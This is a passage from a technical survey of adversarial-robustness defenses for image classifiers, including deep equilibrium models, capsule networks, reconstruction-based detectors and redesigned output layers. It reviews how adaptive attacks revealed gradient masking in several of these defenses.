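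The entropy step also needs to be tested with a stronger attack. Yang, Li and colleagues considered BPDA unnecessary because the step takes place in the forward pass, but BPDA was designed for forward steps that are hard to differentiate. Their PGD attack on the full defense left 55.18% accuracy, and examples built on the same network without the entropy step left 55.19%, so including the step in the attack seems not to have made it stronger. Since the step changes each pixel value by at most ε, BPDA with the identity function would be easy to try. An attacker could also aim for confident mistakes, which already have low entropy.

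Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, brought the stability idea from neural ODEs to DEQs. They treat F(z) = f(z; x) − z as a direction of motion and learn a bowl-shaped function V that should decrease along it. If V doesn't fall fast enough, the module corrects the direction:

$$\hat F = F - \nabla V\,\frac{\max(0,\; \nabla V^{\top}F + \alpha V)}{\|\nabla V\|^2}$$

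For V = z², z = 1, F = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the correction turns an outward motion of 0.5 into an inward one of −0.05. A final layer with orthogonal weights is meant to keep the classes apart. As with neural ODEs, the guarantee covers disturbances of z but does not specify how large a change to the image is safe. V is zero only at the origin, so the motion leads toward the same point for every image.

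Without adversarial training, Chu and colleagues' stabilized DEQ reached 43.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 11.12% for a plain DEQ. But the attack was very weak. Its ten steps of 1/255 were too few to cross the box of allowed perturbations, and an undefended ResNet-56 still reached 36.58%. The stabilized model's accuracy fell by only 1.1 points when the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. With TRADES added, its accuracy at 8/255 was 72.42% under one iterative attack and 48.33% under PGD, which differs mainly in starting at a random point. The 24-point gap suggests that the gradient at the clean image is nearly useless. Chu and colleagues did not test the model against AutoAttack or Square Attack.

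Work on DEQs in 2025 and 2026 has mostly aimed at faster and more stable models. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) introduces a DEQ with exact gradients that needs far fewer evaluations of the layer. This should make attacks much simpler to run, and an adversarially trained version would be a good test of whether the equilibrium structure helps. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) restricts the layer to improve convergence. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) trains a model to predict the settled state from any intermediate one in a few steps. The model's output need not be an exact fixed point, so an evaluator should differentiate through those steps rather than use the implicit gradient.

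### Certified equilibrium models

Another line of work proves robustness instead of testing it with attacks. Most of it uses monotone DEQs, whose weights obey a constraint that guarantees exactly one fixed point and a solver that finds it. For a layer z = ReLU(wz + ux) with one variable, the constraint is w ≤ 1 − m for some positive m. This allows w = −1.5, for which damped steps converge but plain repetition doesn't. The slope of the output with respect to x is at most |u|/(1 − w), and so at most |u|/m. *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) derived sensitivity bounds for monotone layers with many variables. Later that year, *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* described those bounds as the only certification tool available for DEQs and added others, based on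 writing the layer as polynomial equations and inequalities.

Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, compute a lower and an upper limit for every feature. These limits are themselves the fixed point of a second equation. Take z = ReLU(−0.5z + x), where the attacker can choose any x from 0.9 to 1.1. The lower limit l and the upper limit h satisfy

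$$l = 0.9 - 0.5h, \qquad h = 1.1 - 0.5l$$

which gives a range from 0.47 to 0.87. The true range of the fixed point is only 0.60 to 0.73. The interval is valid but three times too wide, because it combines the lowest x with the highest z, which can't occur together.

Interval bounds usually get looser with every layer, so a single equilibrium layer might have an advantage over a deep stack. *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) pursued this idea and proved robustness at ε = 8/255 for 35.28% of CIFAR-10 test images, the best result at the time for networks built from regular convolutions and linear layers. On Tiny ImageNet, the figure was 5.55%. These are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with accuracies under attack.

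*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) scales certification to full-size ImageNet with randomized smoothing. This method classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and derives a certified ℓ2 radius from the vote. It works for any DEQ but is slow, since the solver must run for every copy. Gao, Hou and colleagues sped it up by starting the solver for each copy at the solution for an earlier one, which is usually close.

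This shortcut breaks the proof because the votes are no longer independent. A solver that did nothing, for example, would repeat the first answer for every copy. Gao and colleagues therefore rerun a small sample of copies with the full solver and estimate an upper limit on the share of winning votes that the shortcut got wrong. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote "cat" and the limit is 2%, they count only 8,820. With a noise level of 0.5, this correction reduces the certified radius from about 0.64 to 0.59, ignoring the allowance for sampling error.

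The shortcut reduces accuracy very little. On CIFAR-10, the share of images certified at a radius of 0.5 stayed at 45%, while the time per image fell from 12.9 seconds to 2.6. On ImageNet, the share at a radius of 1.0 stayed at 33%, and the time fell from 88 seconds to 27. An ordinary ResNet-110 with the same noise level certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and was within 3 points of the full DEQ at every other radius tested. Nearly all of this certified robustness therefore comes from the smoothing rather than the equilibrium layer.

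## Capsule networks and reconstruction checks

A capsule network also refines its output in repeated steps, but it usually stops after three, whether or not the output has converged. The steps assign the parts found in an image to whole objects. Researchers expected this assignment to make the network robust. They later expected its ability to reconstruct its input to help as well, because a poor reconstruction may reveal an attack.

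### Votes and agreement

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, describe a capsule as a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, angle or stroke thickness. Each lower capsule i, with output uᵢ, multiplies that output by a learned matrix to get a vote for each higher capsule j. The higher capsule adds up its votes and squashes the sum to a length below 1:

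$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i, \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

Routing by agreement sets the weights c. Each lower capsule starts by dividing its weight equally among the higher ones. After each round, the network adds the dot product of vⱼ and the vote to a running score bᵢⱼ, then applies a softmax to these scores to get the new weights.

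Suppose three lower capsules vote on two classes, A and B. All three votes for A are (2, 0). The votes for B are just as long but point in different directions, (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), so they cancel out. Over three rounds, each lower capsule's weight on A rises from 0.50 to 0.86 to 0.98. The length of A's output rises from 0.90 to 0.97, while B's stays at zero.

During training, a small decoder network reconstructs the image from the correct class's capsule, with all the others set to zero. The training loss includes the squared difference between the reconstruction and the image, which forces the capsule to encode what that particular image looks like.

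In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) replaced the vectors with small matrices and the routing rule with expectation maximization, a clustering algorithm. They stress that an ordinary neuron compares one input vector with its learned weights, while a capsule compares many votes with each other. Votes made up of many numbers rarely agree closely by accident, so a little noise shouldn't make them agree. But ordinary convolutions compute the lowest capsules, and an attack can push all their votes at once in a direction that helps the attacker.

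Capsule networks did well in the first tests. On grayscale photographs of toys in five classes, a one-step attack never lowered the capsule network's accuracy below chance (20%), while an ordinary convolutional network fell well below it. The capsule network also did much better under an iterative attack. But later that year, the same three researchers reported in *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) that capsule networks are as vulnerable to black-box attacks as convolutional ones, a sign of gradient masking.

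### Ordinary attacks

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, trained capsule and convolutional networks to nearly equal clean accuracy on four datasets. They then measured the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that attacks needed. In each cell, the convolutional network comes first and the capsule network second:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | Boundary Attack, labels only | DeepFool, untargeted |
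|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 |

The first two attacks needed smaller perturbations for the capsule network on every dataset except MNIST. DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary, needed larger perturbations on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

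Michels and colleagues conclude that sufficiently sophisticated attacks fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. The table supports this for CIFAR-10 but is less clear for the three simpler datasets, where the smallest perturbation that any of these attacks found was still larger for the capsule network. The capsule network may not really be more robust there, because DeepFool did worse on it than Carlini-Wagner, even though Carlini-Wagner had the harder task of reaching a randomly chosen class. An untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack would probably have found smaller perturbations.

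### Attacking the votes

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) conjecture in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* that routing obfuscates the gradient. The example above suggests how this could happen. After routing, each lower capsule gives B a weight of only 0.02, so changing one vote for B by 0.1 moves B's total by about 0.002, compared with 0.05 in the first round. If an attacker could make the votes for B agree, the weights would shift and B might win, but the softmax is now so flat that changes in the weights contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

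Their vote attack skips the routing. It averages the N votes for each class, squashes the average, and uses the logarithm of its length as that class's logit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\Big(\log\Big\|g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat u_{j|i}(x+\delta)\Big)\Big\|,\; y\Big)$$

Here g is the squashing function. Apart from scale, this average is the same as the first round of routing. The attacker then tests the finished image on the real network.

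On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, PGD on the output capsules reduced a capsule network's accuracy to 17.3%, and PGD on the votes reduced it to 4.83%. On SVHN at ε = 0.047, the figures were 34.82% and 8.11%. An ordinary ResNet-18 fell to nearly 0% on both datasets. The vote attack was much weaker when Gu and colleagues computed a separate loss for each vote and averaged the losses. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 43.31%, because a few very strong votes dominated the gradient.

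The remaining 4.83% is probably not robustness either. In a separate test, adversarial examples built on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the capsule network 97.5% of the time, while examples transferred from a capsule network by the vote attack succeeded only 55.3% of the time. The capsule network used a ResNet-18 to compute its lowest capsules, which helps explain the higher rate. An attacker can therefore ignore the capsules and do about as well as with the vote attack. BPDA with the plain average in place of routing on the backward pass would be another easy test, since the vote attack omits the real routing from the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

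The apparent robustness also shrank under shifts and rotations, which capsules should handle well. When Gu and colleagues shifted test images by up to 2 pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, clean accuracy fell by 7 points, but accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 17.3% to 5.8%.

### With adversarial training

Gu and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on PGD examples and averaged the results over five runs:

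| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | PGD on outputs | PGD on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 79.45% | 43.91% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules | 75.00% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, training attack includes votes | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 87.90% | 36.05% | – |
| SVHN | Capsules | 86.00% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| SVHN | Capsules, training attack includes votes | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

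Under the vote attack, the best capsule network on CIFAR-10 adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy to adversarial training, less than the variation between runs. The output attack alone would suggest a gain of 5.7 points. The capsule network's clean accuracy is also 3 points lower, and on SVHN it is worse than the ResNet on both clean and robust accuracy. Capsules added no measurable benefit here, even though the capsule networks were slightly larger, with about 1.3 million extra parameters in their voting matrices.

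Dynamic routing may contribute little to the robustness of capsule networks. *RobCaps* (2023) found them more robust than a convolutional network with a similar number of parameters, but attributed the gain mainly to the hierarchy of features rather than to dynamic routing.

Newer results are no stronger. *OrthCaps* (2024), which removes redundant capsules, reports 9% higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than an older capsule network under 40-step PGD. That attack computes gradients through the routing, so the gain could come from weaker gradients rather than greater robustness. *CapsFake* (2025), a detector of manipulated images, reports 96.82% recall under PGD. This figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate under attack, because recall is the share of fakes flagged, and a detector that flagged every image would score 100%.

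### Rejecting images that the decoder can't redraw

Since capsules didn't stop black-box attacks, Frosst and colleagues used the decoder to detect them. Their detector redraws each image from the capsule of the predicted class, f(x), and rejects the image if the drawing r is too far from it:

$$\|r(v_{f(x)}) - x\|_2 > \theta$$

If an attack makes a capsule network classify a 4 as a 3, the network's decoder should draw something like a 3, which won't match the image. The detector rejects an image if it differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold θ. This threshold is set to let 95% of clean validation images pass, so the detector wrongly rejects about 5% of clean images.

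The detector may often be responding to the added noise rather than to the misclassification. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 shifts the image by an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, and a decoder that draws clean digits won't reproduce that noise. Frosst and colleagues found that the detector also flags altered images that the network still classifies correctly. If so, an attack that needs less noise should be harder to detect, which is consistent with the results below.

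Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested the detector with an attack designed to evade it. To reach a target class t, the attacker minimizes a combined loss:

$$\beta\, L(f(x+\delta),\, t) + (1-\beta)\,\|r(v_t) - (x+\delta)\|_2$$

The first term changes the prediction, and the second keeps the image close to its reconstruction. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A two-stage version that alternates between fooling the classifier and reducing the reconstruction error worked better. For an untargeted attack, the first step raises the loss on the true class, and the second reconstructs the image from the capsule of the class the network now predicts.

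The useful measure is the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that fool the classifier and also pass the detector. Gu and colleagues later added their vote attack to the two-stage version. These are the undetected rates under untargeted attacks:

| Dataset | Capsules, standard PGD | Capsules, combined attack | Convolutional network with the same check, combined attack | Capsules, combined attack on votes |
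|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 37.9% | 87.7% | 67.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51% | 75.5% | 86.0% | 86.1% |
| SVHN | 68% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The last column comes from separately trained networks, so small differences between it and the others mean little.

The perfect result on MNIST disappears once the attack also targets the reconstruction, and on SVHN the detector catches almost nothing. Even standard attacks can evade the detector without being adapted to it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations, had an undetected rate of 19% on MNIST and 94% on SVHN. Capsules seem to help on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network that Gu and colleagues tested with the same kind of check had a lower undetected rate (81.2%) than the capsule network (86.1%).

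Qin and colleagues point out that the method may not extend to ImageNet, because two photographs of the same kind of object can be far apart in ℓ2 distance, and a capsule for one class cannot encode the rest of the picture well.

### When an attack really changes the image

Qin and colleagues also noticed that many of the undetected images looked like the target class. A "7" that the attack had turned into a "0" sometimes did look like a 0, so that label was reasonable. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea. It defines a network as deflecting an attack if the attacker can succeed only by producing an image that people would also assign to the target class.

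Their new network combined three checks and rejected an image that failed any of them:

- The drawing from the predicted class must be close enough to the image, as before.
- That drawing must be closer to the image than the drawing from any other class.
- The network must assign the drawing to the same class as the image. An extra training loss encourages this for clean images.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an attack designed for these checks succeeded without being detected 28.9% of the time, with 5% of clean images rejected. The rate for two earlier detectors was about 98%. The attack changed the prediction to its random target class only 46.8% of the time, so about 62% of the successful attacks went undetected. Much of the improvement therefore came from the classifier resisting the attack, not from the checks. Such resistance is suspicious in a network without adversarial training, and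 an untargeted attack might well have succeeded more often. The SVHN version of the network used only one round of routing, which leaves all the routing weights equal, so routing by agreement played no part in its results.

To test for deflection, Qin and colleagues asked people recruited online to label SVHN digits. The 1,500 images included clean ones, successful attacks on an ordinary network, and attacks that both succeeded against the capsule network and passed its checks. Five people labeled each image, and the analysis counted only images on which all five agreed. People gave the attacker's target label to 69.7% of the black-box attacks on the capsule network and 14.3% of those on the ordinary one. The share was lower for white-box attacks on the capsule network.

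This difference is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a selected group of images. At most 37% of the black-box attacks on the capsule network succeeded, and some of those then failed the checks. The remaining images may have been the easiest to turn into another digit. The attacks also had a budget of 16/255, and a few strokes can turn one digit into another.

The claim did not hold up on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues show one hand-picked, convincing example per class at 25/255, about three times the usual budget, but acknowledge that attacked CIFAR-10 images don't reliably resemble the target class. An undetected attack on a photograph is therefore usually still an ordinary misclassification.

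### Classifying by reconstruction

A capsule network classifies first and checks the drawing afterward, so an attacker can fool the classifier and then repair the match. Schott, Rauber and colleagues removed the separate classifier in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains one generative model per digit and asks which of them can best reproduce the image. The score for class c is roughly

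$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 - \mathrm{KL}(z)\Big]$$

where G_c(z) is the digit that the model draws from the code z, σ sets how much a mismatch costs, and the KL term penalizes unusual codes. For each class, the classifier tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This gives a direct reason to expect ℓ2 robustness. Suppose an image is at distance 3 from the best drawing of its own class and 7 from the best drawing of any other. A perturbation of length ε changes each distance by at most ε, so, ignoring the KL term, the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 2 to make another class match equally well. With the KL term, Schott and colleagues derived a minimum perturbation of 0.69 for the average test image, assuming the search finds the best code.

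They attacked several classifiers under three norms. The last column limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. The binary versions round every pixel to black or white first:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Binary convolutional network | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
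| Adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Adversarial training with one norm gave little protection under the others, while analysis by synthesis did well under two of the three norms without any adversarial training. The binary version's 77% accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm is largely due to rounding pixels to black or white, since rounding alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. Rounding works because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white already, which isn't true of photographs.

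The search for the best code also makes ordinary gradients unavailable, so Schott and colleagues used numerically estimated gradients, attacks that need only labels, and a new attack that moves the image toward the best drawing of a wrong class. The strongest combination of these attacks needed a median ℓ2 perturbation of 2.3. This is more than three times the proven average minimum, so a better attack could still lower the 80% considerably.

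Scaling up is a bigger obstacle. The classifier needs a separate model and search for every class, and in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 it reached only 54% accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 from Pang and colleagues classifies almost as high a percentage correctly under a ten-step PGD attack.

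## Redesigned output layers

Analysis by synthesis compares an image with the closest match it can generate for each class, and finding those matches takes a long search. Several groups have built a much faster comparison into the last layer of an ordinary network. Each class gets a target, such as a point in feature space or a string of bits, and the network predicts the class whose target best matches its output. These designs replace the usual softmax output, which critics blame for confident wrong predictions.

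### Confidence far from the data

A standard classifier turns an image into a list of features z, computes one logit per class as a weighted sum of those features, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$h_k = w_k^{\top}z + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

The class boundaries in feature space are flat, and confidence grows with distance from them, whether or not any training image had similar features. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for whole networks. If we multiply almost any input by a growing number α, the confidence in one class approaches 100%. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so once α is large enough, each logit changes at a constant rate. With two classes whose logits are 2α and α, the confidence in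 the first is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range. Adversarial examples are also very close to real images, so it makes sense to blame the softmax only if a tiny change in the pixels moves the features somewhere that no training image reaches. If an attacker can instead move the features to where another class's features normally lie, any accurate output layer will confidently predict that class.

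### Radial basis function units

A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds to the distance between the features and a center μ:

$$\phi_k(z) = e^{-\gamma\|z-\mu_k\|_2^2}$$

The constant γ sets how quickly the response fades. With γ = 1, the response is 1 at the center, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and about 10⁻¹¹ at a distance of 5. Features far from every center produce almost no response for any class, which a designer can treat as "don't know".

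Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and suggested RBF networks as an alternative. They tested several classifiers on handwritten digits with a one-step attack at ε = 0.25:

| Classifier | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | 99.9% | 79.3% |
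| Maxout network with hidden layers | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF units, no hidden layers | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF classifier's average confidence on clean images was 60.6%, so a defender could have rejected most of its mistakes. But it misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and the attack was not designed to produce confident mistakes.

Deep RBF networks are hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues had little success with gradient descent, and *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the same problem with a related type of unit. With γ = 1, the slope of an RBF unit's response is about 0.7 at a distance of 1 from its center but only about 10⁻¹⁰ at a distance of 5, so features that start far from every center get almost no training signal. The same small gradients hinder an attacker who differentiates through the unit, which can make an RBF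 network look robust.

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided this problem by leaving out the exponential and using the distance itself. This was partly a return to LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, which compared its features with a fixed pattern for each character. In the newer version, the distance to class k is

$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^{\top}f(x) + b_k\|_p^p$$

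where f(x) stands for the features, A and b are learned, and p is 1 or 2. The network predicts the class with the smallest distance, or rejects the image if even that distance exceeds a threshold. (The capsule networks in the previous section rejected images by their reconstructions instead.) The training loss is

$$d_y + \sum_{j \neq y}\max(0,\; \lambda - d_j)$$

It pulls the features toward the correct class and pushes them away from every other class until the distance reaches λ.

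On handwritten digits, this output layer had 99.22% clean accuracy without rejection, against 99.06% for the same small network with a softmax. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then set the threshold so that clean accuracy fell to 98%, and attacked 100 images with L-BFGS, a method that searches for a small perturbation leading to a chosen class. These are the average changes per pixel (root mean square) that the attack needed:

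| Training | Softmax | RBF with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| With noise added to the images | 0.075 | 0.116 |

Fooling the RBF network took perturbations about 1.5 times as large, with or without the noise. The gain may be real, but it is modest, and a better attack could reduce it.

Untargeted attacks made the network look far more robust because most of the attacked images were rejected. Those attacks lowered the score of the correct class, which can move the features away from every center. An attacker who wants a wrong label should move them toward a wrong center. An iterative targeted attack reached an average of 3.9 of the nine wrong classes per image on the RBF network without noise, and only 1.0 on the softmax network, although it made larger changes to the images.

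Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested only digits, the easiest case. Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) proposed a related design that uses radial basis functions to transform a network's convolutional features, and reported 64.25% accuracy on digits at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein reduced this to 0.00% with AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 30.50%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the network on every image.

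### Class centers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) object to the softmax for a different reason in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. The usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by moving features farther out, which spreads each class thinly. Earlier work suggested that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification. Packing each class's features tightly might give the network enough examples in the regions that matter.

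Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss does this by giving each class a fixed center μ:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

All the centers have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and point in directions as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centers is −1/9, so the squared distance between them is 2 × 100 × (1 + 1/9), or about 222. The network predicts the class with the nearest center.

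Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, let the network learn its centers w. For an image with features f and k possible classes, they add this term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\|f - w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - w_j\|_2 + \|w_y - w_j\|_2\Big)$$

The first part of the loss pulls the features toward the correct center. The rest pushes them away from the other centers and pushes the centers apart. A similar loss at several intermediate layers separates the classes before the output.

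The argument for this design is that no attack can succeed if an attacker can move the features by at most λ and the features of images from different classes are always more than 2λ apart. This is correct, but the training loss only increases the separation and doesn't limit λ. Multiplying all the features by ten would put the classes ten times as far apart and would also let an attacker move the features ten times as far. Fixed centers prevent this rescaling, but they don't stop a small change in the pixels from moving the features from one center to another.

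### Aiming at the centers

For models trained without adversarial training, Pang and colleagues reported 24.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% at a slightly smaller perturbation budget. An ordinary network should score close to zero, so both results would be impressive if they were real.

Most attack software takes logits as input. For a network with class centers, the natural logit is the negative squared distance to each center. An image whose features lie on the correct center has a logit of 0 for that class and −222 for the others. Tramèr and colleagues found values near 0 and −200 in the real network. With a gap that large, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero in single precision, so the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero.

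PGD would have to move the features more than a quarter of the way to another center before the gradient returned. After the features have covered a fraction t of the straight line to that center, the gap between the two logits is 222(1 − 2t). The wrong class's probability rounds to zero until this gap falls to about 103, at t = 0.27.

Dividing the logits by a large constant, which had defeated an earlier defense, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimized the squared distance to each wrong center in turn:

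$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

Here g(x) denotes the features of image x. The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is 2(g(x) − μᵢ). It is largest when the features are far from the target μᵢ, which is where the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

Pang and colleagues attacked the distances directly in the original paper, and their 24.8% comes from such an attack, so Tramèr and colleagues' statement that the paper contained no adaptive attack isn't quite right. The untargeted version of Pang and colleagues' attack maximized the distance to the correct center, which doesn't always bring a misclassification closer. For example, if three centers lie on a circle of radius 10, with the correct one at (10, 0), moving the features from there to (20, 0) increases this loss but also moves them farther from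 both wrong centers. The targeted version had a suitable loss but apparently targeted only one wrong class per image, while the later attack targeted all nine.

Croce and Hein tested both defenses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with AutoAttack, using a deep residual network for each:

| Attack | Max-Mahalanobis centers | Learned centers at several layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 89.16% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 8.16% |
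| Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | 0.00% | 1.13% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 33.91% |
| All four together | 0.00% | 0.28% |

For the fixed centers, the 89-point gap between the two versions of Auto-PGD comes entirely from the choice of loss. The learned centers failed even under cross-entropy, so the original attack was probably too weak. It took ten steps of ε/10, which is too short a distance to cross the box of allowed perturbations.

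Mustafa and colleagues had looked for signs of gradient masking and found none. Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks beat black-box attacks, and accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew. When they added the new loss term to the attack, the accuracy of the network without adversarial training fell by only 0.1 points. A defense can evidently pass all these checks and still have almost no robustness.

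### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami (2019) borrowed an idea from telecommunications, where a message includes extra bits so that the receiver can correct errors. Each class gets a codeword, and a separate classifier predicts each bit. A code for four classes could look like this:

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
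| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two classifiers learn to separate dogs and ships from cats and trucks, the third separates dogs and trucks from cats and ships, and the last two separate trucks and ships from cats and dogs. The network then predicts the class with the nearest codeword. If the classifiers output 10000 for a cat, whose codeword is 00000, one bit is wrong, but the cat's codeword is still the nearest. If they output 11000, two bits are wrong, and the network predicts a dog, whose codeword is 11100.

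In general, if any two codewords differ in at least d places, the code can always correct

$$\Big\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

wrong bits. Here d is 3, so the code corrects one. A 16-bit code whose words differ in eight places corrects three. Longer codes correct more errors, but no code for ten classes can guarantee to correct more than about 28% of its bits.

This works well against random errors. If each of 16 bits is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, four or more are wrong less than 1% of the time. An attacker's errors aren't independent, though. To get a cat classified as a dog, the attacker needs to flip only two of the first three bits. A single perturbation can also work on several classifiers at once. Suppose five classifiers are linear, their gradients are at right angles to each other, and flipping any one of them takes a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length.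 Adding the five perturbations flips all five bits, and the sum is only √5, or about 2.2, times as long as each one.

Verma and Swami trained the classifiers on different groupings of the classes so that adversarial examples for one wouldn't fool the others. This makes sense against an attacker who can see only one classifier, but a white-box attacker can see them all and add up their gradients.

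The original results included nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a warning sign discussed in an earlier section, because no classifier can really score above 10% at that budget. Verma and Swami instead took the steep drop in accuracy on the same curve as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. It passed each classifier's output through a sigmoid, took logarithms, applied a softmax to combine the bits into class probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. Each of these steps can round a small number to zero or flatten the gradient, and together they were extremely unstable.

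The attack removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to less than 20% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, started five times for each, and kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if later steps lost it. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) also disputes the robustness of such networks.

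### Replacing the last layers with a forest

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) deliberately removed the gradient by cutting off a trained network's last layers and training a random forest on the remaining features. The forest takes a vote among many decision trees, which have no gradient, so standard white-box attacks can't run on the full model. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, they kept the first five layers because the relative difference between clean and attacked features jumps from 0.17 to 0.43 at the sixth.

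The layers below the forest still have gradients. An attacker can use these gradients to match the features of an image from another class, or can substitute the discarded layers for the forest when computing gradients (BPDA). Ding and colleagues tested adversarial examples built on the original network, but their attack minimized the change needed to reach a chosen class. Such examples barely cross the boundary, so they often fail on a slightly different classifier. A fair test would use the whole perturbation budget to push each image as far as possible into a wrong class.

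### With adversarial training

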